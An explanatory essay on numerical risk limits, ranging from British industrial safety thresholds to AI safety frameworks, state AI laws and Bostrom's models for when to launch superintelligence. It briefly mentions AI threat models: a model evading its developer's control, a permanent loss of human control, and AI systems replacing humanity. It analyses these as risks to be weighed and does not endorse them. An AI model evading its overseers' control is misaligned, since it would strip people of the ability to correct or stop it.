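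Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) judged a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 intolerable for people who had not chosen the risk. It reasoned that they should face at most a tenth of the risk in the most dangerous ordinary jobs, where about 1 worker in 1,000 died each year. The limit was about the same as the average person's risk of dying in a traffic accident. HSE judged a yearly risk below 1 in a million broadly acceptable. That was roughly the risk of electrocution at home, which does not change how people behave. For new nuclear stations, HSE adopted a stricter benchmark of 1 in 100,000.

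Between the two boundaries, the operator must make the risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). An operator may refuse a safety measure only if its cost is grossly disportionate to its benefit. Suppose 1,000 people living near a plant each face a 1 in 100,000 risk of being killed by it each year, and a new valve would halve that risk for the plant's remaining 40 years. The valve would prevent 0.2 deaths on average. If preventing one death is worth £2 million, the benefit is £400,000. A valve that cost £500,000 would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test, but ALARP would probably require it. HSE expects operators to spend a larger multiple of the benefit when the risk is higher, though neither it nor the courts have fixed the multiples.

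Limits on individual risk do not account for how many people could die at once. If 10,000 people each face a risk of 1 in a million a year, one of them may die every century on average, or all of them may die together once in a million years. Both patterns satisfy the same limit and have the same average toll. HSE gives the example of a supermarket near a hazardous plant, where the risk to any one shopper is tiny because nobody stays long, but the building would be full of people if an accident happened.

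### Frequency-number curves

To limit the risk of disasters, regulators plot the frequency, F, of accidents that kill N or more people against N. A plant passes if this frequency-number curve stays below a limit line. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* sets one point on that line. An accident that kills 50 or more people is intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year.

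To extend the line to other numbers of deaths, a regulator has to choose a slope. A simple rule is

F(N) = 1/5,000 × (50/N)^α

where α, the aversion exponent, expresses how much worse large accidents are than the same number of deaths in small ones. With α = 1 the rule is neutral, so a hundred times as many deaths requires a hundredth of the frequency. With α = 2, it requires a ten-thousandth.

| Deaths in one accident | Highest yearly frequency, α = 1 | Highest yearly frequency, α = 2 |
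|---|---|---|
| 50 or more | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 500 or more | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 500,000 |
| 5,000 or more | 2 in a million | 2 in 100 million |
| 5 million or more | 2 in a billion | 2 in 100 trillion |

A plant exactly on the neutral line would kill an average of 0.023 people a year in accidents with 50 to 500 deaths, and another 0.023 in accidents with 500 to 5,000. For a plant exactly on the squared line, the larger accidents would cause only a tenth as many deaths a year as the smaller ones.

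The starting point of a limit matters as much as its slope, and it came from political judgment rather than calculation. Canvey Island, on the Thames, has a cluster of fuel and chemical plants. HSE studied the danger to residents, the operators made improvements, and ministers judged the remaining risk just tolerable. A government committee on transporting dangerous substances then used Canvey to set its limit at 500 deaths once in 5,000 years, with a neutral slope. That limit allows an accident killing 50 once in 500 years. HSE's later limit, which it also traces to Canvey, is ten times stricter.

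HSE calls its figures guidelines and says that the limits on individual risk "rarely bite", because public concern usually has more influence on which risks are judged unacceptable. It later estimated that about 50 of Britain's roughly 1,400 major hazard sites exceeded its limit on the risk of accidents with 50 or more victims.

### Do larger disasters need a steeper line?

Giving mass deaths extra weight is easiest to defend when a disaster threatens a large share of a population. Large accidents also do damage that a death count omits, as when a reactor accident makes land unusable for decades. HSE's official policy gives mass deaths no extra weight, but its guidance for hazardous sites, *COMAH Safety Reports*, gives them some. Inspectors judging whether the cost of a safety measure is grossly disproportionate are supposed to take account of "large numbers of people being killed in one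 go". An operator may therefore have to spend more to prevent one accident with 100 deaths than 100 accidents with one death each.

The opposing view is that a regulator with a limited budget should save as many lives as it can, which means counting each death equally. A steeper line can move money from common accidents to rare ones and increase the total number of deaths.

Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1984), in *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents*, objected to models that use only the number of deaths, whatever the exponent. They argued that an accident's effect on society depends largely on what it signals about future risk, as at Three Mile Island. They proposed replacing these models with detailed accounts of the events an accident would set off.

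The objection is strong against using N^α to predict how society will react, but weaker against a limit on how many people an industry may kill, since that limit does not need to predict anyone's reaction. Signal value can also enter through F, the estimated frequency. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 90% chance that a plant will have a certain serious failure once in 5,000 years on average, and a 10% chance that it will have one every 50 years. If the failure happens in the first year, the probability of the higher rate rises to about 92%. Even if the failure hurt nobody, the plant now probably breaches its limit. Updating F in this way treats the alarm as evidence about future accidents, and lets a regulator conclude that a frightening event revealed very little.

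### A collider and the end of the world

Such limits become demanding when extended to human extinction. In 1999 some people feared that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a new collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York, might create a "killer strangelet", a hypothetical particle that would convert the Earth into strange matter. Theory gave strong reasons to think this impossible. Two groups of physicists also argued from experience that the risk was small, because cosmic rays have caused similar collisions for billions of years and the Moon and stars are still there. One group concluded that the chance of a rapid catastrophe in ten years of experiments was below 2 in 100 million. The other gave several upper bounds, depending on its assumptions, and the weakest was 1 in 100,000.

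Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, accepted these figures for the sake of argument and multiplied them by the 6 billion people then alive. The first bound allowed up to 120 expected deaths, and the weakest up to 60,000. No government would have approved the collider if it were certain to kill 120 people, so the bounds alone could not justify calling it safe. The second group had described one early bound, about 1 in 10,000, as leaving "a comfortable margin of error", but dropped such language after Kent criticised it.

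These were upper bounds, and the true risk was probably zero. Kent's test is whether people would be content to go ahead if the risk were as high as the bound. He also derived a limit from existing policy. Under British radiation rules, a yearly chance above 1 in a million of an accident that would kill about five people was unacceptable. Scaling that limit in proportion to 6 billion deaths gives about 1 in 1,000 trillion a year. If the lives of future generations count too, and humanity could survive for another billion years at its present size, the limit becomes ten million times stricter.

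Extending HSE's neutral line to 6 billion deaths gives a limit of about 2 in a trillion a year, which is 2,000 times looser than Kent's. Neither limit uses an aversion exponent, and they differ only because Kent's starts from a rule about radioactive waste and HSE's from one about chemical plants. The physicists' bound of 2 in 100 million over ten years, or 2 in a billion a year, is about 1,200 times even the looser HSE limit.

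One objection to Kent's argument is that it ignores the benefits of physics. He replied that benefits might justify a risk but could not make it negligible, which is what the collider's defenders had called it. Another objection is that such strict limits would stop all progress. Kent replied that further theoretical work and cautious early experiments could have greatly lowered the upper bounds on the collider's risk.

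Some physicists preferred an "asteroid test", under which an artificial risk of extinction is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk from asteroids, perhaps 1 in a billion a year. Kent objected that the existence of an unavoidable risk does not justify adding an avoidable one. An industry that killed 10,000 people a year could not defend itself by noting that far more people die of natural causes.

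The harder problem is that nobody can confirm Kent's limits by observation. Even if an experiment had run safely since the Big Bang, the rule of three would only put its yearly risk below about 2 in 10 billion. A safety case for meeting the limits therefore has to rest on theory, and AI developers have no theory of their models as well tested as the one physicists had for the particles concerned. Kent's procedural advice is easier to apply to AI. He wanted institutions to agree on acceptable risks before anyone proposes a particular experiment, and to involve experts who have no stake in it.

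### Capability thresholds for AI

After a summit in Seoul in 2024, twelve AI companies published safety frameworks that rely mainly on capability thresholds. Each threshold describes something a model can do, such as giving an amateur meaningful help with a biological weapon. If tests show that a model has reached a threshold, the company must add safeguards or stop.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the twelve documents on 65 criteria, many adapted from aviation, nuclear power and finance. Scores ranged from 8% to 34%. None of the companies expressed the risk it would accept as a combination of severity and probability. OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars, and xAI used more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in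 damage. Neither gave a probability, so neither threshold can be placed on a frequency-number curve. The companies also set no measurable standards for safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum share of attempts that get past them. Two frameworks, OpenAI's and Anthropic's, allowed the company to consider whether competitors' models already posed the same danger, so standards could fall across the industry without any company violating its own framework.

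The scores measure what companies wrote down, and companies may do more than they promise. The industries used for comparison also had decades to develop their rules.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommends that a company or regulator first state an acceptable probability of a given harm, then work out which capabilities and safeguards would keep the risk below it. Day-to-day decisions would still depend mainly on capability tests, which are more reliable than estimates of risk.

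Suppose 20 groups a year seriously try to start a pandemic, and a model without safeguards would raise each group's chance of success by 0.1 percentage points. The model would then add 0.02 pandemics a year. If the regulator's limit is 1 in 100,000 a year, safeguards must stop 99.95% of the attempts to use the model. With only 2 groups, the requirement falls to 99.5%, and with 200 it rises to 99.995%. A company has to state its assumptions to do this calculation, though the number of attackers remains uncertain.

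### Arguments over a number for AI

Koessler and colleagues argue that numerical limits can keep company decisions in line with public concern, direct safety spending where it reduces risk most, and make it harder for a company to decide what is acceptable after seeing its own test results. They also warn that a limit gives companies a reason to produce low risk estimates.

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, want AI regulation to follow aviation more closely. They note that no major AI law or framework states acceptable risk in measurable terms. Under their proposal, a public authority would set an acceptable failure probability and the conditions in which it applies, and a statistical test would check whether a system meets it. The test feeds a system many slightly altered inputs, records its confidence in the likeliest wrong answer each time, and fits a bell curve to the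 results to estimate the chance of an error. On small networks of about 300 neurons, where exact calculation is possible, the estimate was within 1% of the true figure.

For very rare failures, the result depends on the shape of the curve far from any sample. Levy and Perl concede that the bell curve does not fit every kind of system or input. Their method also covers a system's own errors but not deliberate attacks, so it suits automatic brakes much better than a model that could help someone build a weapon.

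The main argument against numerical limits is that nobody can estimate the risk well enough. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, warn that estimates for rare or novel catastrophes may yield a very broad range rather than a clear line. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, attribute a lack of stable scientific consensus to the speed of technological change.

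The available estimates of catastrophic risk from AI are far above the limits for other industries. HSE's neutral line would allow an accident with a million deaths about once in 100 million years. The specialists in the 2025 Delphi study put the chance of a catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities at 21.5% by 2030, or almost 5% a year. Their category also included large financial losses and damage to institutions, and they were judging a whole field rather than one plant. But if only a thousandth of their estimate concerned mass deaths, it would still exceed the line several thousand times over. The choice of exponent can't explain a gap that large. Unless the specialists overestimated the risk by an enormous factor, AI would fail a test that chemical plants pass.

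A limit can also lead to the wrong decision about whether to deploy a system. The hypothetical AI system saves 20 lives a year on average despite a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of killing 20,000 people. HSE's neutral line allows an accident of that size only once in 2 million years, so the system breaches the limit by a factor of 2,000, and a strict regulator would withhold it. The limit covers the deaths the system might cause but not those it prevents. This does little harm where another technology can provide the same benefit, as with electricity from a nuclear station, but much more where the alternative is existing medical practice. A limit on rare disasters therefore works better as a requirement for justification and smaller first releases than as an automatic ban.

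Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, are more concerned with who sets the limit. They argue that AI companies are taking over a decision that belongs to democratic institutions, and they cite the nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr, who thought technical experts should measure risks and leave others to decide which to accept. They also reject average human performance as the standard for safety-critical systems, because AI fails in different and less predictable ways. This objection is sound for failures that harm many people at once, but the human record remains the right comparison for everyday harm, such as ordinary road crashes.

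Whoever sets a limit also has to decide whether it applies to each source of risk or to all of them together. HSE noticed that any reactor in a national programme could cause the accident, so the programme is riskier than any single plant. If twenty reactors each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of a large release per year, their combined chance is about 1 in 5,000 per year. The risks from twenty AI developers that each met a limit would add up in the same way.

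### What the law counts as a catastrophe

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish their safety frameworks. Stelling and colleagues note that a company can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework, although it is unclear what would count as a violation.

The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done at least one of these things:

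- given expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or acts that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed them, without meaningful human oversight
- evaded the control of its developer or user

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, originally set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, and did not require the harm to come from a single incident. Amendments in 2026 brought its definition into line with California's. Both states therefore use almost the same number of victims as HSE's limit for chemical plants, but neither sets a probability like HSE's 1 in 5,000 years. Companies and courts are left to decide how probable a "foreseeable and material" risk must be.

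Harm spread over many small events falls outside these definitions. They would not cover the 900 deaths a year from a 1% rise in suicides among chatbot users, because no single incident would involve more than 50 people. For the same reason, they would not cover a diagnostic model that caused doctors to miss a few more heart attacks in every hospital. Some sudden disasters would also fall outside them. If a faulty update led a model to give bad medical advice that killed 60 patients in a week, that might be a single incident, but bad advice is not on the list. It is unclear whether the definitions would cover a model that extorted $1,500 from each of a million people without human oversight, because a court would have to decide whether the $1.5 billion loss was one incident or a million.

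Leaving out everyday harm is reasonable if other laws deal with it, and some do. California regulates companion chatbots separately, and the FDA regulates many medical systems. SB 53 also requires developers to report some smaller events, including any death or injury caused by loss of control over a model. But Raman and colleagues think the most probable serious harms are cumulative, such as discrimination or job losses from widely used systems, and they criticise company frameworks for concentrating on single catastrophic events.

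Removing the words "single incident" from the statutes would not be enough to cover such harms, because a company cannot count them as it can count the victims of an explosion. No study could detect 900 extra suicides among a billion users, for example. A workable limit on everyday harm would have to apply to a measured rate, such as the increase in serious diagnostic errors in a randomized trial, and would need a different threshold for each kind of product.

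## Delaying superintelligence while people die of ordinary causes

A numerical limit on disasters counts the deaths a technology might cause but not those it might prevent. Both numbers could be enormous for superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at almost every intellectual task. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) weighs the deaths it might prevent against those it might cause. About 170,000 people die every day, mostly of disease and old age. Superintelligence might cure both, but it might also kill everyone. The paper surprised many readers because Bostrom, a philosopher, was known for arguing that preventing human extinction should come first.

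Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery, rejecting the common comparison with Russian roulette. A patient with severe heart disease faces a small risk of death each day, which adds up to near-certain death within months. Bypass surgery could kill the patient at once but could also bring many years of better health. The patient could wait for a more skillful surgeon but might die first. The disease stands for ordinary mortality, and death on the operating table stands for extinction.

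The paper considers only people alive today, an approach philosophers call a person-affecting view, and leaves future generations for later work. It also warns that its models do not by themselves support any policy.

### Launch now or never

The simplest model has two options, launching superintelligence immediately or never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. Bostrom assumes that a successful launch would cut everyone's yearly risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%. At that constant rate, people would live another 1/0.0007, or roughly 1,400, years on average. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when

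(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which means that x must be below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

The limit is so high because failure would take 40 years from each person and success would add 1,360. If success gave each person only 60 more years of life instead of 1,400, x would have to be below 1 − 40/60, or one third. If those 60 years were also twice as good as life is now, they would count as 120, and the limit would rise to two thirds.

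Even a one-third risk is far beyond any regulator's limit on disasters. Bostrom's model allows so much risk because it counts the deaths a launch could prevent and treats extinction as no worse than a very large number of individual deaths.

### How long to wait for a safer launch

"Now or never" leaves out the option of launching later, when safety research has lowered the risk. Bostrom's second model adds it. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before launch (1/40) and m₁ the rate after a successful one (1/1,400). The risk of extinction starts at p₀ and shrinks at a continuous rate r. Average remaining life after a launch at time t is then

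(1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt))/m₁

The first term is the years people live before the launch. The second is the years that follow, which only those who live until the launch and survive it will enjoy. The total is highest if the launch happens when the extinction risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

or immediately, if the risk is already lower than that. The table applies this formula. A fall of 10% a year means 10% of the remaining risk, so 50% becomes 45% after one year.

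| Risk if launched today | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year | Risk falls 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | no wait | no wait | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | no wait | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | no wait | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |
| Launch once the risk is down to | 69% | 19% | 3.4% | 1% |

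The justified wait is short when safety research is very fast, because it soon finishes most of the work. Unless the risk is extreme, the wait is also short when research is very slow, because waiting achieves little. Only high risk combined with fairly slow progress justifies waiting a decade or more. A starting risk of 50% is not an extreme assumption, since the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50% in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026).

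The model overstates how many people die during a short delay. Its constant death rate of 1/40 a year means that 2.5% of the population, or about 200 million people, die each year. The actual figure is 170,000 deaths a day, or 62 million a year, which is about 0.75% of 8.2 billion people. The actual rate is lower because most people alive now are young, and it will rise as they age. With a death rate of 1%, the best wait for a risk that starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year is about 17 years instead of 9, and the risk at launch is 8% instead of 19%.

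### Valuing later years less

Some people care less about benefits the further off they are. Economists represent this with a discount rate, for which Bostrom's middle value is 3% a year. Discounting shrinks the value of centuries of extra life much more than the loss of the next few decades, so it favors caution. In the formula for the best launch risk, the discount rate is added to the denominator.

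If the risk starts at 50% and falls 10% a year, this lengthens the wait from 9.4 to 11.3 years. The effect is much larger when safety research is slow. If the risk falls only 1% a year, the best choice changes from launching at once to waiting 29 years.

The effect reverses if life after a successful launch would be much better as well as longer, because an impatient person then wants the better life to start soon. If life became ten times as good, a 3% discount rate would shorten the wait in the first case from about 9 years to 4. Bostrom also considers people who would refuse a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately. This lengthens the waits, though not dramatically.

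The best date therefore depends on preferences that no one can measure well for the whole world. It also differs between people, because someone who is old, ill or poor has less to lose from an early launch and less time to wait for a safer one. So Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst-off would favor launching earlier.

### Moving fast, then pausing

Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once developers have a system that is ready to deploy, because they can then study it and use it to help with the research. He expects progress to slow later, as the easy problems run out. He concludes that developers should be "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning they should build a deployable system quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment.

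Suppose a finished system has a 20% chance of killing everyone. The risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for four months, then 25% a year for a year, then 5% a year, so it reaches 10% after 16 months. In the original model, waiting at the final rate is worthwhile only if the risk is above 32%, so the best choice is to launch. A more realistic death rate of 1% lowers that threshold to 15%, but launching is still best. If the risk starts at 50%, however, it is still 25% after 16 months. Launching is then best under the original model, but waiting several more years is better with the more realistic death rate. The advice to pause is therefore less sensitive to these assumptions than the advice to keep the pause brief.

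Bostrom also models a pause that depends on tests. A system with a 20% chance of causing extinction fails each test 20% of the time. Developers launch sooner after a run of passes and later after failures, which works better than setting a fixed launch date. Such tests can reveal a terrible system, but they don't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. A system with a 20% risk would pass five tests in a row about a third of the time.

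The paper lists many ways for a pause to backfire:

- Development could move to less careful countries or to military programs.
- Computing power could pile up during the pause and cause a dangerous leap afterwards.
- A pause that comes too early could discredit a later one that is needed more.
- A temporary halt could become permanent.

wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, presses the last point. The post argues that progress depends on a flow of investment that would be hard to restart, so a pause would probably bring on a long slump in AI. Bostrom thinks the least risky kind of pause is one in which a leading developer uses up its lead over competitors, because it ends by itself when they catch up. He also observes that such leads are only a few months long, which limits how much safety this kind of pause can buy.

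### Doubts about the medical gains

The case for launching early depends on medicine that does not exist. Bostrom calls his figure of 1,400 years conservative because superintelligence might also prevent accidents and infections. But the figure holds only if the treatments reach everybody, and existing cures often don't.

If one person in ten had 1,400 years left to live after a successful launch and everyone else still had 40, the average would be 176 years. Launching would then raise average life expectancy as long as the risk of it killing everyone was below 77%. The average doesn't show that nine people in ten would face up to a 77% chance of death for no gain.

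Delaying superintelligence would do less harm if other advances extended life. Bostrom writes that if a treatment developed without superintelligence cut deaths from aging by 90% within five years, a 50-year delay would carry a smaller risk of death than a 10-year delay does now. Some readers objected that he treats this as a side case instead of estimating how likely it is. His tables do include a fall in mortality to the level expected after a successful launch, and with a 3% discount rate this makes the best pauses only moderately longer.

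The objection applies more strongly to a comparison between launching now and never launching. Diagnostic tools and drug research that use AI can continue during a pause on superintelligence, so only part of AI's medical benefit has to wait.

### Killing 97% to save 3%

A footnote in the paper allows the risk to be read as the expected share of humanity that dies. One commenter pointed out that the simple model therefore gives two choices the same score. The first is to launch a superintelligence with a 97% chance of killing everyone and a 3% chance of giving everyone 1,400 years of life. The second is to kill 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% can live that long. Almost everyone would call the second monstrous, but the commenter added that the first is worse if one cares at all about future generations, because the survivors of the second could have children.

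Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only that developing superintelligence would raise life expectancy at risks up to 97%, not that such a risk is acceptable. His later models include more of the relevant considerations. He also argued that deliberately killing people may differ morally from letting technology advance, even if the results are the same, and that some people care about equal outcomes as well as equal chances.

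These replies are reasonable, but they support the main point, because if killing differs from letting a risk happen, or if equality matters, life expectancy alone cannot decide when to launch. The later models have a milder form of the same problem. If the risk starts at 50% and falls 5% a year, their best launch date comes when it is still 32%.

### Future generations and consent

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects to Bostrom leaving out future people. He calls the restriction "a kind of deniability clause" because it lets Bostrom disown a reckless conclusion as merely the output of a calculation. Bostrom has told other critics that he would not endorse the person-affecting view as a complete morality, but thinks it is one part of a plausible view and worth working out separately, as he did with the interests of future people in earlier papers. He also argued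 that voters and governments give little weight to people who don't yet exist.

Most budgets do favor people alive today, but people can care less about future generations and still care whether there are any. Even a little concern for them greatly changes how long to wait. Another reader proposed a test in which people alive today would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for later generations. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, they would wait about 20 years instead of 9 and launch at a risk of 6% instead of 19%.

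Häggström also doubts that the models describe what living people want. He expects that if you asked the average person what chance of dying in an AI disaster would be worth a thousand-year life, they would find the question absurd and would not name even 1%. Bostrom argues that people's concern for their families roughly cancels out, because grandparents would delay superintelligence for the sake of the young and the young would hurry it for the sake of the old. His argument leaves out people who want humanity to continue, or who don't want to live for centuries.

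Häggström also objects that the paper doesn't mention consent. He thinks a unanimity rule would amount to a ban, so he asks for the support of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone builds superintelligence. The surgery comparison makes this objection hard to avoid, since a surgeon needs the patient's permission even when the operation would clearly lengthen the patient's life. In the September 2026 poll, 77% of American adults wanted companies to slow down or stop developing powerful AI, which is some evidence that most people would refuse consent for now.

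A developer who launches a system that might kill everyone imposes a new danger on people who refused it. Delay raises a problem of consent too, because a majority that votes to wait also decides for a dying minority who would rather take the chance, but nobody inflicted old age on that minority.

### Barnett on the utilitarian case for delay

Many supporters of delay argue that the loss of all future generations would outweigh almost any number of deaths today. Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI start-up Mechanize, disputes that this follows from utilitarianism, the view that the right action produces the most well-being overall. An asteroid that killed everyone would end civilization, but AI systems that replaced humanity might build one of their own. If those systems were conscious, or had preferences that mattered morally, an impartial utilitarian would have to count their well-being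 too. Barnett concludes that the usual case for delay depends on an unstated preference for the human species.

Barnett accepts that a utilitarian could defend delay by arguing that AI systems would not be conscious, or that they would suffer, but he objects that people rarely make that argument. Critics reply that he hasn't shown an AI civilization would be worth as much as a human one, and that its values would probably be much further from ours than our grandchildren's will be. Barnett answers that an AI civilization could as easily turn out better as worse.

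If nobody knows which, a utilitarian has a strong reason to wait and find out. A ten-year delay is a tiny part of a future that could last millions of years, while replacing humanity would be permanent. Barnett's argument is more persuasive as a warning against assuming that every extinction scenario destroys all future value.

Barnett's case for speed also rests on the interests of people alive now. He considers a ten-year pause that cuts the risk of extinction from 2% to 1%. About 680 million people, 8.3% of the world's population, would die during the pause. If AI could have saved them, the pause would lose about eight times as many lives as the 82 million it would be expected to save by reducing extinction risk.

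### What a year of delay has to achieve

Barnett's calculation implies that delaying superintelligence by a year benefits people alive today only if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than about 0.75 percentage points, since about 0.75% of people die each year. This assumes that a successful launch would have saved everyone who died during that year. If it would have saved half of them, the break-even figure would be half as large.

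Someone who puts the risk at 2% should therefore reject any delay of more than three years, even one that removed the risk completely. At Irving's 50%, a ten-year delay breaks even if it lowers the risk to about 45%. People who disagree about delay may value everyday deaths the same way and differ only on the size of the risk and how quickly research can reduce it.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) shows how much depends on the second question. Gan models a developer in the final stage of building AI that outperforms top experts. The developer first spends all its computing power on safety research, then follows its original development plan up to a year late. Its computing power doubles every six months, so after a year's wait the plan needs only an eighth of that power instead of half, and the developer can use some of the rest for more safety research.

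In one scenario, this lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 8%, which is about 90 times the break-even figure for a year, but customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years. "Catastrophe" here means a permanent loss of human control, which might not kill everyone. Gan took the scenario's main inputs from the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. No policy in the scenario can meet both the limit on monthly risk and the one-year deadline unless safety research is at least 57% as productive as he assumes, and nobody has measured that productivity.

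Death during a delay is as final for the person who dies as death in an extinction. But the survivors of a delay can still launch superintelligence, using whatever they have learned, whereas nobody can correct a mistake that causes extinction. Life expectancy calculations don't capture that difference. Counting everyday deaths is still worthwhile because it shows the harm a pause does. This is a reason to favor pauses that make time for specific safety work and expire unless someone makes the case for renewing them. That case would be hard to prove, because a year's delay can be worthwhile if it lowers the risk by one percentage point, and tests like those in Bostrom's model can barely distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk.

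## Weighing a catastrophe whose probability is unknown

Bostrom's life-expectancy model depends on the risk of extinction, which nobody knows. Regulators have the same problem with smaller catastrophes. They may know roughly how many people a failure could kill and how many lives a system saves each year, but have no reliable estimate of how often such a failure will happen.

### What a quiet record can show

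Suppose an AI system prevents 5,000 deaths a year but has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a disaster that kills 10 million people. The disaster's expected harm is 10,000 deaths a year, twice what the system prevents, so withholding the system is the better choice. Yet there is a 98% chance (0.999²⁰) that 20 years would pass without a disaster, in which case observers would see only the 100,000 lives saved.

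The comparison depends entirely on the probability:

| Yearly chance of the disaster | Expected deaths a year | Chance of 20 quiet years | Compared with 5,000 steady deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100,000 | 82% | 20 times as many |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 98% | Twice as many |
| 1 in 2,000 | 5,000 | 99% | Equal |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 99.8% | A fifth as many |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 99.98% | A fiftieth as many |

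Twenty years without a catastrophe are likely at every rate in the table. If a regulator starts out thinking that rates of 1 in 100 a year and 1 in 100,000 a year are equally likely, 20 years without a catastrophe lower the probability of the higher rate only from 50% to 45%. The expected toll falls from about 50,000 deaths a year to 45,000, which is still nine times the steady harm.

People nevertheless treat such records as reassuring. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) discusses what the writer Nassim Taleb called the Lucretius problem, the tendency to assume that nothing worse can happen than what already has. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (Sunstein, 2024) quotes a similar complaint from the economist John Maynard Keynes, that people cope with unknown odds by treating the present as a better guide to the future than experience justifies.

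Delaying a decision for lack of data, a common reason for delay, helps only if someone uses the time to gather evidence, for example by testing the system's safeguards. Waiting to see whether a disaster happens provides almost no information. Until 2023, guidance to American regulators suggested that they consider deferring a decision when they lacked data, while warning that delay also does harm.

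### Heavy tails

A technology could cause disasters of many sizes, and the total expected deaths depend on how quickly disasters become rarer as they get larger. Suppose it has a 1 in 100 chance each year of causing a disaster that kills 1,000 people. The distribution has a thin tail if each tenfold rise in deaths makes a disaster 20 times rarer, and a heavy tail if it makes a disaster only three times rarer.

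| Deaths in the disaster | Expected deaths a year, thin tail | Expected deaths a year, heavy tail |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 5 | 33 |
| 100,000 | 2.5 | 111 |
| 1 million | 1.3 | 370 |
| 10 million | 0.6 | 1,235 |
| 100 million | 0.3 | 4,115 |
| 1 billion | 0.2 | 13,717 |
| Total | about 20 | about 19,600 |

With the thin tail, ignoring disasters that kill more than a million people would lower the total of 20 by about 1. With the heavy tail, the largest disaster accounts for 70% of the total. Limiting the list to disasters of up to 100 million deaths would cut the total to about 5,900, and without a limit the total would be infinite. Even with the heavy tail, a disaster that killed at least 10,000 people would happen only about once in 200 years, so a few decades of records would rarely distinguish the two cases.

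In 2009 the economist Martin Weitzman showed, in work on climate change, that a heavy tail can come from ignorance alone. Analysts who estimate the spread of possible outcomes from limited data are unsure how wide that spread is, and allowing for this doubt raises the estimated probability of extreme outcomes. Weitzman combined this with the standard economic assumption that each further loss hurts more as people get poorer. If the hurt grows without limit as people approach having nothing, it can grow faster than the probability shrinks, and the expected loss becomes infinite. He argued that someone has to put a finite value on the worst outcome, and that the result of the analysis may depend heavily on the value they choose. He did not conclude that society should spend everything it has on prevention.

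The economist William Nordhaus objected that a society that treats a possible catastrophe as an infinite loss would pay any amount to avoid even the smallest chance of it. Howard makes the same objection to fears of AI in *Apocalyptomania*. If human extinction counts as an infinite loss, no promised benefit could justify going ahead with AI, however unlikely extinction is.

This is a good reason to reject infinite losses but a weak reason to ignore extinction, because the number of people alive today is finite. A 1 in a billion yearly chance of killing all 8.2 billion of them amounts to about eight expected deaths a year, which a modest medical benefit would outweigh. At 1 in 10,000 a year, the expected toll is 820,000. Treating extinction as an infinite loss also fails to rank the options, since withholding AI could carry a tiny chance of extinction too, perhaps by leaving people without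 a defense against some future disease.

### Planning for the worst case

Another approach is to decide without probabilities by using maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Sunstein illustrates it with an example from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner. Option A leads to either $100 or being shot, and option B leads to either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Someone who has no idea of the odds should choose B. If the chance of being shot were known to be one in ten million, A might be better.

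Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar at Harvard, is mostly against using this rule in regulation. Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*, calls it a terrible idea in general because it is likely to make people worse off, but finds it attractive under four conditions:

- The worst outcome is very bad and not improbable.
- It is highly improbable, but so bad that its expected harm still justifies removing it.
- The tail is so heavy that very bad outcomes are more probable than merely bad ones.
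- Nobody can assign probabilities to the outcomes, a situation economists call Knightian uncertainty after Frank Knight.

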